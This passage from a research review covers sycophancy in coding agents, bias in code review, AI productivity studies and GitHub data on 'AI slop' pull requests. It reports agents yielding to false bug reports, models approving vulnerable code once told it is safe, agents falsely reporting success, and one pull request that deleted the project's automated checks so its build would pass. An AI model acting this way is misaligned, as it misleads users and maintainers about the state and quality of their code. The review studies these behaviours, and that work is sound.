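Agents also give in to mistaken complaints that they could test themselves. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), standard agents edited source files after more than half of such complaints. Making them record which claims they had tested before replying cut these needless edits by 38% to 60%. Telling agents to stand firm was a poor alternative because, in a small test on unfinished work, agents with that instruction left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports.

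Some current models resist false claims. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test in which the user insisted on a claim that the project's documentation contradicted. Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never silently went along with the claim, while OpenAI's Codex tool did every time. Each result comes from only six replies, so the test can reveal a large difference between models but can't estimate a rate.

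### Changes that nobody needed

An agent can also wrongly accept that code needs to be changed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. Five models proposed undesirable code changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling the models to reproduce the bug first helped, but they then tended to do nothing when a bug was only partly fixed.

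Coding agents also tend to comply with repeated requests for unnecessary changes. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, a simulated user asked Codex and Claude Code ten times in a row to tidy up code that was already clean. In 3,000 requests across five models and 60 small codebases, the agents left the code unchanged only 454 times. Most of the improvement in quality came with the first request. The simulated user was deliberately unreasonable, and editing code on request isn't obviously a fault. But a real user who can't tell when code is finished could behave much the same way, and a maintainer would then receive a larger patch with no added benefit.

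Evidence on the newest models is thin. The most recent models in Mao and colleagues' comparison date from July and August 2026. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports results from Anthropic's automated audit, which scores sycophancy from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77, over roughly 4,000 investigations each. The audit measures unprompted excessive praise, agreement or apology in general, so it can't show how often Opus 5.5 would give in to a false bug report.

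### Reviewers told that the code is safe

A model's opinion of code can also change with the description that comes with it. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, asked six models to look for security flaws in 247 vulnerable files and 250 files in which developers had fixed the flaw. They worded the request neutrally or asserted that the code did not contain the specific type of flaw. These are the shares of files that four of the models flagged as vulnerable:

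| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral wording | Vulnerable files, told safe | Fixed files, neutral wording | Fixed files, told safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

The models were poor reviewers even before anyone vouched for the code. Under neutral wording they flagged nearly all the fixed files too, as the last two columns show, so the drop in the first two columns doesn't mean that the assurance turned good reviewers into bad ones. Some of the fixed files may have had other real flaws, but even when the models flagged a vulnerable file, they often gave a wrong reason. The assurance mostly made the models less likely to flag any file. For the two Claude models it also widened the gap between how often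 they flagged vulnerable files and fixed ones, though Sonnet 4.5 then missed about a quarter of the vulnerable files.

Other studies fit this reading. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites work by Shahriar and colleagues, who found that such cues affect how readily a model flags code more than how well it tells good code from bad. It also cites a test on 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that crude assurances could backfire with working review tools, but a determined attacker could usually write a description that got a vulnerable change approved.

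Leading questions have a similar effect on judgements of code quality. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026), models looked for "code smells", or signs of poor design. Leading prompts reversed up to 72% of their decisions about unchanged code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models also often concluded that correct code failed to meet its requirements. A contributor who asks a model to check a patch may therefore get false reassurance or a false alarm, depending partly on how they word the question.

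### What agreement does to the user

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, the most relevant experiment on users, researchers asked 24 undergraduates to debug two machine-learning programs, one with a deliberately agreeable AI tutor and one with a tutor that corrected their misconceptions. With the correcting tutor, students achieved on average 49.3% of the possible improvement in the program's performance. With the agreeable tutor they achieved 4.8%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

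The students asked the two tutors a similar number of misguided questions and relied on both about equally, but they spent more time following bad advice from the agreeable one. One student received code that confirmed a wrong idea, took this to mean they were on the right track, and spent several more exchanges trying to make the code run. The students rated the tutors as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference related to agreeableness.

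The agreeable tutor left students with their wrong beliefs but didn't make them significantly surer of them, whereas the correcting tutor made them less sure. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary sycophancy, because the correcting tutor was better informed than a normal assistant would be. A separate model with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions for both tutors.

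Larger experiments outside programming have produced conflicting results on confidence. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments on personal disputes, with a total of 1,604 participants. In the live-conversation experiment, people who talked to a sycophantic model rated their own behaviour as more right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, than people who talked to a less sycophantic one. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

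In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), by contrast, people became more confident after discussing their opinions with an AI, whether it was objective or sycophantic. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between four versions of the AI, though participants rated the objective version as less respectful (3.66 out of 5, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic). Simply talking a question through may raise confidence. The discussions averaged only 3.4 exchanges, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect that builds up over several evenings.

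### From sycophancy to slop, link by link

In the proposed chain of events, a model endorses a weak idea, its user gains confidence and submits the work without checking it, and a reviewer has to deal with the mistake.

Researchers have tested the first link most thoroughly. Models endorse bad ideas about code, but at very different rates. In most of the experiments, researchers planted the errors or scripted the complaints, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

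The evidence for the second link is mixed. Agreement can leave a programmer's misconceptions in place, and it made people surer of themselves in personal disputes, but *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* found no measurable effect on confidence. Leaving misconceptions in place may be enough to produce slop, because someone who already believes in a bad patch doesn't need to become more confident to send it if they hear no objection.

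The third link is an inference, because none of these experiments on users followed people as far as submitting work to a project. The students in *Invisible Saboteurs* were solving a set exercise that no stranger was going to review. People might check more carefully when their name is on a public proposal, or less carefully when they expect a maintainer to check for them. A direct test would randomly assign contributors an agreeable or a critical assistant, then record what they checked, what they submitted and how long the reviews took.

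A bad submission takes up a reviewer's time, whatever led to it. The uncertain part of the fourth link is how much of that time is due to sycophancy. A model's agreement is responsible for a bad submission only if an honest answer would have led the contributor to fix or abandon the work. Suppose 100 people each have a bad patch and a model endorses 40 of the patches. If 30 of those 40 people would have ignored a warning, sycophancy accounts for at most ten bad submissions. None of these studies measured how many people would have ignored a warning.

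Sycophancy could also add work after submission. Some contributors paste reviewers' comments into a chatbot. If a reviewer has misread correct code, a sycophantic chatbot might accept the complaint and break the code. Similar deference to mistaken users may contribute to some of the chatbot-inspired theories that people post to forums, but that is also an inference.

Incentives could explain much of the same behaviour without sycophancy. Someone who wants a bounty or something to put on a CV may never ask whether the work is good. A more critical model would do little to stop that person, but removing the reward might.

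Inexperience is another explanation, and it can lead users to reject even correct advice from a model. One student in *Invisible Saboteurs* believed that a program could not have a certain fault, dismissed the correcting tutor's accurate warning, and later rated that tutor as unreliable because of the warning. A newcomer to a project may likewise lack the knowledge to recognise good advice.

False confidence can also come from an agent's inaccurate report of its own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that developers use these reports to decide what to do next, and studies cases in which agents admitted, when challenged, that a claim had been inaccurate or unsupported. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent working with business software almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was correct. A contributor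 who trusts such a report can submit broken code even without giving the model an opinion to agree with. Requiring models to show the test results behind each claim might solve this problem, but training them to disagree more would not.

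## Experiments on how people review and trust AI-assisted work

A reviewer who learns that AI helped write a patch may judge the patch, or the person who sent it, differently. Researchers can isolate this effect by showing people identical work with different labels. They have also measured how review changes when a model writes the code, or when an AI reviewer comments first.

### Identical code with different labels

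*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company. The researchers showed them the same Python code and said that a man or a woman had written it, with or without AI. On an 11-point scale, the engineers rated the coder's competence at 6.80 on average without AI and 6.18 with it, according to Dataconomy (2025). The drop is about 9%, or roughly a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings varied). It was a drop in ratings of the coder, though LeadDev reported it as a drop in ratings of the code. Dataconomy reported no significant effect on ratings of the work itself.

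Stated AI use lowered women's ratings twice as much as men's. Women's ratings fell by 0.83 points, which together with the overall average implies a fall of about 0.4 points for men. The penalty was largest, at 26% according to LeadDev, when men who did not use AI rated women who did. Older engineers' ratings also fell more than those of younger engineers.

Some of this penalty could be a reasonable inference, because code partly written by a model is weaker evidence of the engineer's own skill, even though the code is equally good. But that does not explain why women lost more, or why the penalty depended so much on who was judging. Only 41% of the company's engineers had adopted AI. Those who had not adopted it marked AI users down by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 among those who had.

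In a 2025 paper, Schilke and Reimann found a more general loss of trust in people who disclose that they used AI. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants on tasks from analytics to creative writing, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell by 18% among investors who learned that an advertisement had involved AI, and by 20% among clients whose graphic designer admitted using it. It fell even when people had used AI only for proofreading, and whether they disclosed this voluntarily or because they had to. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

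### A workplace where nearly everyone uses AI

The best test of these findings with developers comes from Microsoft. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 of the company's software engineers to review four short code changes in October and November 2025. Each change had an invented author, presented as either a junior or a very senior engineer, and a description that stated whether the author had used AI to help generate the code. The researchers randomly assigned these labels, so each piece of code appeared under all of them.

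The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments reviewers left. Its estimated effect on competence ratings was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). A penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company would have been a drop of about 0.28 standard deviations, well outside that range. Reviewers did, however, rate supposedly senior authors 0.18 standard deviations more competent, and they rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when it carried a senior engineer's name.

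Almost all the participants (97.8%) used AI to generate code, and Butler and colleagues think this is why the penalty vanished. The explanation fits the near-zero penalty among AI users at the Chinese company. It also fits an experiment that Huang and colleagues ran before language models were in common use. Engineers in that experiment rejected patches more often when the label named a machine as the author. That label described a program working alone, whereas the Microsoft label described a person using a tool.

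Some of the engineers may have overlooked the AI disclosure. It was one line in a short message, while the author's job title stayed at the top of the screen. Butler and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had noticed the disclosure. In the optional written feedback, 28 of 238 responses about AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 responses about the other code, so at least some participants had read it. When asked for the author's level, participants gave the displayed one in only 48% of reviews. Butler and colleagues believe many thought the question was about how skilled the author seemed.

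Open-source maintainers are probably more divided about AI than Microsoft's engineers. A maintainer who uses coding agents every day may react to disclosed AI use much as Microsoft's engineers did, and one who objects to AI on principle may react more like the non-users in China. A contributor usually can't tell in advance which kind of maintainer will review the patch.

### Recognising AI-written work without a label

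Maintainers constantly have to guess who or what wrote an unlabelled submission. The label experiments leave out this step, and none of them measured how often developers guess correctly. The copy-editors in Shaib and colleagues' work judged whether a text was slop, not whether a model wrote it. This evidence is therefore not a good basis for saying that experienced reviewers can, or can't, recognise AI-written code or technical prose by eye.

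Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers sometimes act on such guesses anyway. How many of the guesses are wrong depends on the share of submissions that are AI-written as well as on the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose that 30 of every 100 pull requests are AI-written, and that a maintainer spots 70% of them but also suspects 20% of the human-written ones. The maintainer then suspects 21 AI-written pull requests and 14 human-written ones, so 40% of the suspicions are wrong. If 80 of the 100 were AI-written, the same maintainer would suspect 56 AI-written pull requests and 4 human-written ones, and under 7% of the suspicions would be wrong.

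Reviewers also learn little about a contribution's quality by correctly guessing whether AI wrote it. A reviewer who correctly identified the well-tested fix described earlier as AI-written would still be wrong to reject it.

### Disclosure and discovery

Schilke and Reimann also found that people were trusted less when somebody else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. Writing for the University of Arizona, they describe the decision whether to disclose as a choice between accepting a backlash now and risking a worse one later.

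Suppose disclosing AI use lowers trust by 10 points, discovered concealment lowers it by 20, and *q* is the probability of discovery. Concealment then lowers trust by 20*q* points on average, so a contributor who cares only about being trusted would conceal AI use whenever *q* is below 50%. If disclosure lowered trust by only 1 point, the contributor would conceal it only when *q* was below 5%.

A project can try to change either number in this comparison. It can try to raise the chance that undisclosed AI use is discovered, which is difficult if people and software often guess wrongly. Or it can try to reduce the penalty for disclosing AI use, which Microsoft's results suggest can be close to zero where AI use is ordinary. Making disclosure compulsory does not reduce the penalty by itself, since Schilke and Reimann found the penalty under compulsory disclosure too. Such a rule could even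 make matters worse for honest contributors if others ignore it, because reviewers would then apply their extra suspicion only to the people who complied.

Reviewers with limited time still have a legitimate interest in knowing that a patch's author did not write every line, since the author may be less able to explain the code. But this disclosure can lead reviewers either to read the code more carefully or to think less of the author.

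### Time and attention during review

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with 32 participants, reports that code labelled as generated by a language model took longer to review than unlabelled code but got no closer scrutiny. If this holds more widely, disclosure adds to the review burden without making review more thorough.

Reviewers also say they divide their time differently when a pull request is AI-written. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time each took, for human-written and AI-written pull requests that were good enough to consider merging. Writing feedback ranked 0.81 places lower for AI-written work, while coordinating with other people, including whoever had prompted the model, ranked 0.38 places higher. Rankings can't show whether the total time rose or fell.

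More experiments concern the AI reviewer that comments first. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews under three conditions:

- The developers reviewed the program with no help.
- They started from a review written by GPT-4.
- They started from a review that named every planted fault. The researchers had written it themselves but told the developers that it was automatic.

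The developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. They concentrated on the lines it had pointed to, whereas developers working without it commented on a wider range of places. GPT-4's help increased the number of minor faults they found, but not the number of serious ones. They saved no time and felt no more confident in their reviews.

A current model would probably find more of the serious faults than GPT-4 did. But the third condition simulated a reviewer that found every planted fault, and it did not save time either, because people still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. An AI reviewer would save them time only if it were good enough for them to stop checking and they had reason to believe that it was. Tufano and colleagues used programs of at most 528 lines that the developers had never seen, so the results may differ in a large project that a maintainer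 knows well.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a similar problem in a randomised trial at a company whose tool drafted a patch in response to each reviewer comment. During October and November 2024, reviewers who could see these patches spent 5.5% longer on each change. They felt obliged to check the AI's patch as well as the author's code. The increase disappeared when the company collapsed the patch on the reviewer's screen and left it open for the author, who then had to check it.

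Developers often like AI reviewers even where the time savings are doubtful. At the Swedish company WirelessCar, developers tried one AI tool that reviewed each change before they did and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the AI to review first, though *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) notes that this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that developers at another company marked 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments as resolved. But pull requests there took longer to close on average, and developers complained of faulty and irrelevant comments, according to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the delay.

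### Patches that pass the tests

Benchmarks for coding agents usually count a patch as correct if it passes automated tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared this standard with maintainers' own in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. It recruited four active maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues without being told where the patches came from.

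The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much competent reviewers can differ over the same change. METR therefore scored the models relative to that 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the maintainers' score was 24 percentage points below the automated one.

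METR sorted the reasons for refusal into three main groups. Some patches were poor code, such as those that were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Some fixed the issue but broke other code. Others passed the tests but did not properly fix the issue. This last group most resembles typical slop, which looks competent on the surface, because the test result would have reassured both the contributor and a hurried reviewer. GPT-5 did worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

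The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI, so an open label can't have biased them, though they may have guessed or recognised some of the old human patches. The agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would, which put them at a disadvantage, but METR helped them by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the refusal rate does not describe current agents. METR thought better instructions and feedback could solve many of the problems. The finding more likely to last is that code can pass a project's tests and still not satisfy its maintainers, which matters for any rule that lets contributors submit whatever passes.

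### Felt speed and measured speed

Developers also misjudge how AI affects their own productivity. In METR's experiment *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed 246 real tasks in large projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

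Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had made major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues saw little difference between pull requests made with and without AI, either in quality or in how long developers spent revising them after review. The developers were experts working on their own projects, and they seem to have done the extra checking themselves instead of leaving it to reviewers.

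The 19% figure is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and METR (2026) published its results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 experienced contributors | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
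| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

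METR has since tried other methods. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up. The pilot compared two models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger.

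METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in value. METR could inspect public results of the work in two of the seven cases where people claimed at least a tenfold gain, and was confident that both people had overstated it.

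At AI companies the gains may be large. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher expressing a personal view, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output there, though others at METR disagree. Kwa's calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which critics of AI slop dispute.

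Current tools therefore probably save experienced developers time, and the 2025 slowdown is no longer a reason to doubt that. Developers may well still overestimate the speedup, however. A contributor who feels three times as fast has an incentive to send more patches, even if much of the extra work has little value to the project.

### Strangers and regular contributors

In most label experiments, a person judges one piece of work by a stranger they won't deal with again. Maintainers, however, see whether a contributor answers questions, learns the project's conventions and returns to fix what broke. An initial penalty for the AI label might fade after several good patches. It might also discourage a newcomer from sending another patch, leaving the maintainer without the evidence to correct the first impression. A half-hour experiment can't distinguish these outcomes.

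Butler and colleagues roughly compared laboratory results with reviews at work, but for seniority rather than AI. An earlier analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google found that senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of meeting heavy resistance than junior ones. Butler and colleagues compared this difference with the effect of job title on reviews of identical code, and estimate that bias could account for about a third of it. The rest would come from real differences in the work and other factors that the title alone does not capture. Nobody has made the same comparison for AI labels.

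The effect of discovering that someone hid their use of AI is particularly hard to study in a single session. In a long collaboration, the discovery could cast doubt on everything the person had contributed before, and a maintainer might feel obliged to check that work again. The loss of trust could then be much larger than the one Schilke and Reimann measured. But long acquaintance could also reduce the loss if the earlier work had held up well.

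Records of what happens after merging can fill part of this gap. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls for studies that link a pull request's origin and the evidence available at review to later defects and maintenance. Early, coarse data of this kind come from the company with the doubling target. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* attributes the extra fixes to people being busier rather than to worse code. The data did not show which files each change touched, so some of the fixes may have been unrelated to the AI-written code.

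## What repository records show about pull requests

GitHub keeps a public record of who sent each pull request, when it arrived and whether maintainers merged it, so researchers can study millions of real submissions instead of a few dozen staged reviews. But the records often don't show whether AI wrote the code, and they never show how long a reviewer spent on it. Researchers work around the first gap by comparing the years before and after AI tools spread, or by looking for pull requests that a maintainer or a coding agent has labelled.

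### A forecast for 2025

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked for a change across whole projects. The title compares slop to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a server by flooding it with traffic. They chose 294 active GitHub projects from a directory that points newcomers to suitable issues. Each project had at least 5,000 stars (bookmarks that roughly measure popularity). After removing accounts marked as bots, they had about 1.2 million pull requests and 820,000 issues from 2023 to 2025.

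They had no comparable group of projects untouched by AI, so they compared each measure with a forecast of itself:

1. They counted pull requests and issues each week and worked out what share were merged or completed, giving busier projects more weight.
2. A statistical model learned the usual level and weekly variation of each measure from 2023 and 2024.
3. The model projected that pattern into 2025, as an estimate of what would have happened without a surge in AI use.
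4. The researchers averaged the weekly gaps between the forecast and what actually happened.

The table gives these gaps as a percentage of the forecast. One-time contributors are people who submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a project, and recurring contributors are everyone else.

| Measure in 2025 | All contributors | Recurring contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
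| Pull requests | +6.80% | +6.91% | +5.84% |
| Merge rate | −1.06% | −3.45% | −18.18% |
| Issues | −8.12% | −12.40% | +4.00% (not significant) |
| Share of issues completed | −3.40% | −8.09% | −10.30% |

The 18.18% fall is relative. The merge rate of one-time contributors was about 9 percentage points below forecast, which implies a drop from roughly 50% to 40%. This is a large change for newcomers, but it barely affects the overall average because one-time contributors sent only about 5% or 6% of all pull requests.

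Across the 294 projects, about 520 more pull requests arrived each week than forecast, or some 27,000 over the year. One-time contributors sent only about 25 of the weekly 520, which would be one extra pull request per project every twelve weeks if spread evenly.

The increase was uneven, however. Kibana, a data-visualisation program from the company Elastic, averaged 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. If it would otherwise have stayed at its 2024 level, Kibana alone would account for about a third of the 520.

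The small fall in the overall merge rate needs some caution because it is smaller than the fall in either group, although the mix of contributors hardly changed. With that mix, falls of 3.45% and 18.18% should produce an overall fall of about 4%. The mismatch probably arises because each measure had its own forecast, and it suggests that the overall figure could be wrong by a few percentage points.

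### Weaknesses of the forecast

Afroz and colleagues expected the number of issues to rise, but it fell. They suggest that AI affected pull requests first because coding tools matured before tools that search code for bugs and report them. Issues rebounded towards the end of 2025. The 2025 figures for issues are weak evidence about AI, however, because the issue measures failed a placebo test. When the researchers pretended that the surge had begun in January 2024, they found significant effects on issues where there should have been none, so issues were probably already changing for other reasons. The pull request measures passed the same test.

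The researchers describe this test only for contributors as a whole, so the 18.18% figure lacks the same check. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests*, Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) followed 1,117 pull requests from newcomers to 37 of GitHub's most popular projects, all addressing issues that maintainers had labelled as suitable for beginners. The merge rate was 61.9% in the year to June 2023, 48.5% in the next year and 42.2% in the year to June 2025. Much of the decline therefore came before 2025, and some of the gap that Afroz and colleagues found may be a continuation of it.

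AI could also have contributed to the earlier decline. Newcomers' descriptions of their changes became markedly longer from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. But neither longer descriptions nor the amount of code predicted rejection. The merge rate for new features also stayed near 54%, while the rate for bug fixes fell from 83.5% to 45.9% in two years. It is not obvious why a general increase in bad AI-written work would leave new features unaffected.

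The start of 2025 is a crude marker for AI use because developers adopted the tools gradually, and GitHub's growth or other changes that year could also have affected the results. Merge rates can also fall because maintainers have become stricter or slower, even if submissions are no worse. Hoshikawa and colleagues found signs of such a change in Godot, a game engine project that went 17 months without labelling any issue as suitable for beginners and updated its contribution guidelines to discourage spam during that time.

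### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

To avoid the problem of dating AI use, Raskin and colleagues looked for slop that maintainers had already identified. They searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests with "slop", or a similar phrase such as "ai spam", in the title or a label. Maintainers often add such words to submissions they reject. After removing 173 false matches, the researchers had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects, up to the end of July 2026.

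The earliest one is from July 2024. The monthly count stayed at five or fewer until mid-2025, then reached 50 in October 2025 and 342 in May 2026. It was nearly as high in June and July.

Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 pull requests and closed 97.9% without merging them. The median time to closure was about six hours, but that doesn't show how long anyone worked on a pull request. A maintainer may have closed one in seconds after it had waited overnight, or spent hours testing another.

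Most slop was ordinary in size. The median flagged pull request changed 37 lines in two files. Raskin and colleagues compared this with research by Gousios and colleagues from before AI coding tools. The median in that research was also two files, but projects merged about 85% of pull requests. Two-thirds of the flagged pull requests linked to an issue, so many senders were at least trying to address a reported problem.

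Senders disclosed AI use from the start in only 13.9% of the pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. These figures don't show how often contributors in general disclose AI use, because people who follow disclosure rules may also do better work and avoid the label. Only 4.1% of senders protested when a maintainer flagged or closed their work.

The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 accounts. The median account had sent one, and the most prolific had sent 52. McGugan's description of people who send batches to many projects therefore fits a minority of these accounts, though the search would have missed pull requests they sent to projects that don't use the word.

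### Reasons for rejecting slop

These and failed builds were the most common reasons maintainers and bots gave for flagging or closing the pull requests. One pull request could have several reasons.

| Reason | Given by maintainers | Given by bots |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 439 | – |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | – |
| Changes made no sense | 122 | – |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 54 |
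| Change had no value | 92 | – |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 79 |
| Sender's profile looked suspicious | 82 | 12 |
| Duplicated another pull request | 76 | – |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 10 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 | – |
| Failed to build | 42 | – |

Some of these faults are easy to verify. A maintainer can try building the code, and a bot can check whether the sender filled in the template. But a maintainer has to understand the project's intended design to see that a "fix" removes deliberate behaviour or guards against a fault that can't occur. One pull request to the monitoring program Uptime Kuma removed the configuration for the project's automated checks so that the build would pass.

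"Looked AI-generated" is the least informative of the stated reasons. It may be a fair summary of several faults that an experienced maintainer noticed at once, or a guess based on style. The records don't show which, and nobody checked how many of the guesses were right.

Raskin and colleagues count 439 pull requests with no stated reason, about a quarter of the total, although they write that most had none. Two projects supplied 339 of these pull requests. In the other projects, maintainers gave no reason for about one flagged pull request in ten. The missing reasons may therefore reflect the habits of two busy teams more than a general practice, and some maintainers may have explained themselves in private.

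### What the search for slop misses

The same two projects supplied about 42% of the pull requests in the whole collection. Transformers, a library for running AI models, supplied 454, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, supplied 291. The median affected project had four or five.

Both projects have strict rules on AI, which may have raised their totals. Click rejected a pull request under a ban on all generative AI, and Transformers rejected one under a ban on AI in first contributions. Maintainers with such rules may apply the label to work that another project would have reviewed.

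The 76 projects out of 10,000 counted as affected are those that had used the vocabulary of slop. Others may receive as much slop and never use the word. They may close it silently, delete it or label it "invalid". Seven of the pull requests disappeared between the researchers' first search and their closer reading, and others had probably gone before the search began. Raskin and colleagues therefore treat their total as a minimum.

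The trend is also uncertain because the phrase "AI slop" was becoming more popular. Some of the rise from mid-2025 could come from maintainers applying the term to submissions they had previously just closed. That is a weaker explanation for the rise from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, when the term was already well known.

### How often maintainers merge agents' work

Coding agents often leave identifying traces in pull requests, such as an account name, a standard prefix on the branch name or a line of text in the description. The public dataset AIDev collects pull requests with these traces. One release contained 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects, according to *VeeReview* (2026).

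Several research groups have used AIDev to compare agents. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied projects with more than 100 stars. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, required at least 500 stars and left out pull requests that only bots had reviewed. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, gathered newer data from popular Python projects. Their counts give these merge rates:

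| Agent | Over 100 stars, Dec 2024–July 2025 | Over 500 stars, without bot-only reviews | Python projects, to Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 71% | 90% |
| Cursor | 65% | 71% | 54% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 61% | 76% |
| Devin | 54% | 54% | 38% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 59% | 69% |

The same agent's rate can differ by more than 20 points between samples, so these rates are a poor way to rank the agents. Developers choose which agent to use and which tasks to give it, and projects differ in how they review its work. All the figures come from 2025 or earlier, before the current models.

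These rates are still far above the 0.6% that Raskin and colleagues found for flagged slop, so someone evidently finds most work by identifiable agents acceptable. Flagged slop and identifiable agent work also overlap less than one might expect. AIDev includes agents that a project's own developers run, whereas a stranger can paste chatbot code into an ordinary pull request without any sign that AI wrote it. In comparisons of "agent" and "human" work, that pull request counts as human.

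Comparisons within the same projects are more informative. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two of them. Li and colleagues found that popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones. Watanabe and colleagues found that pull requests made with Claude Code were merged less often than human-written ones by the same people in the same projects.

Rejection doesn't always mean that the agent failed. Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests and found clear signs of technical failure in 35.7%, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons: they were duplicates, had gone stale, were only tests, or had been replaced by something else. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Duplicates still take up reviewers' time, so these figures are a better measure of the agents'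 ability than of the burden on maintainers.

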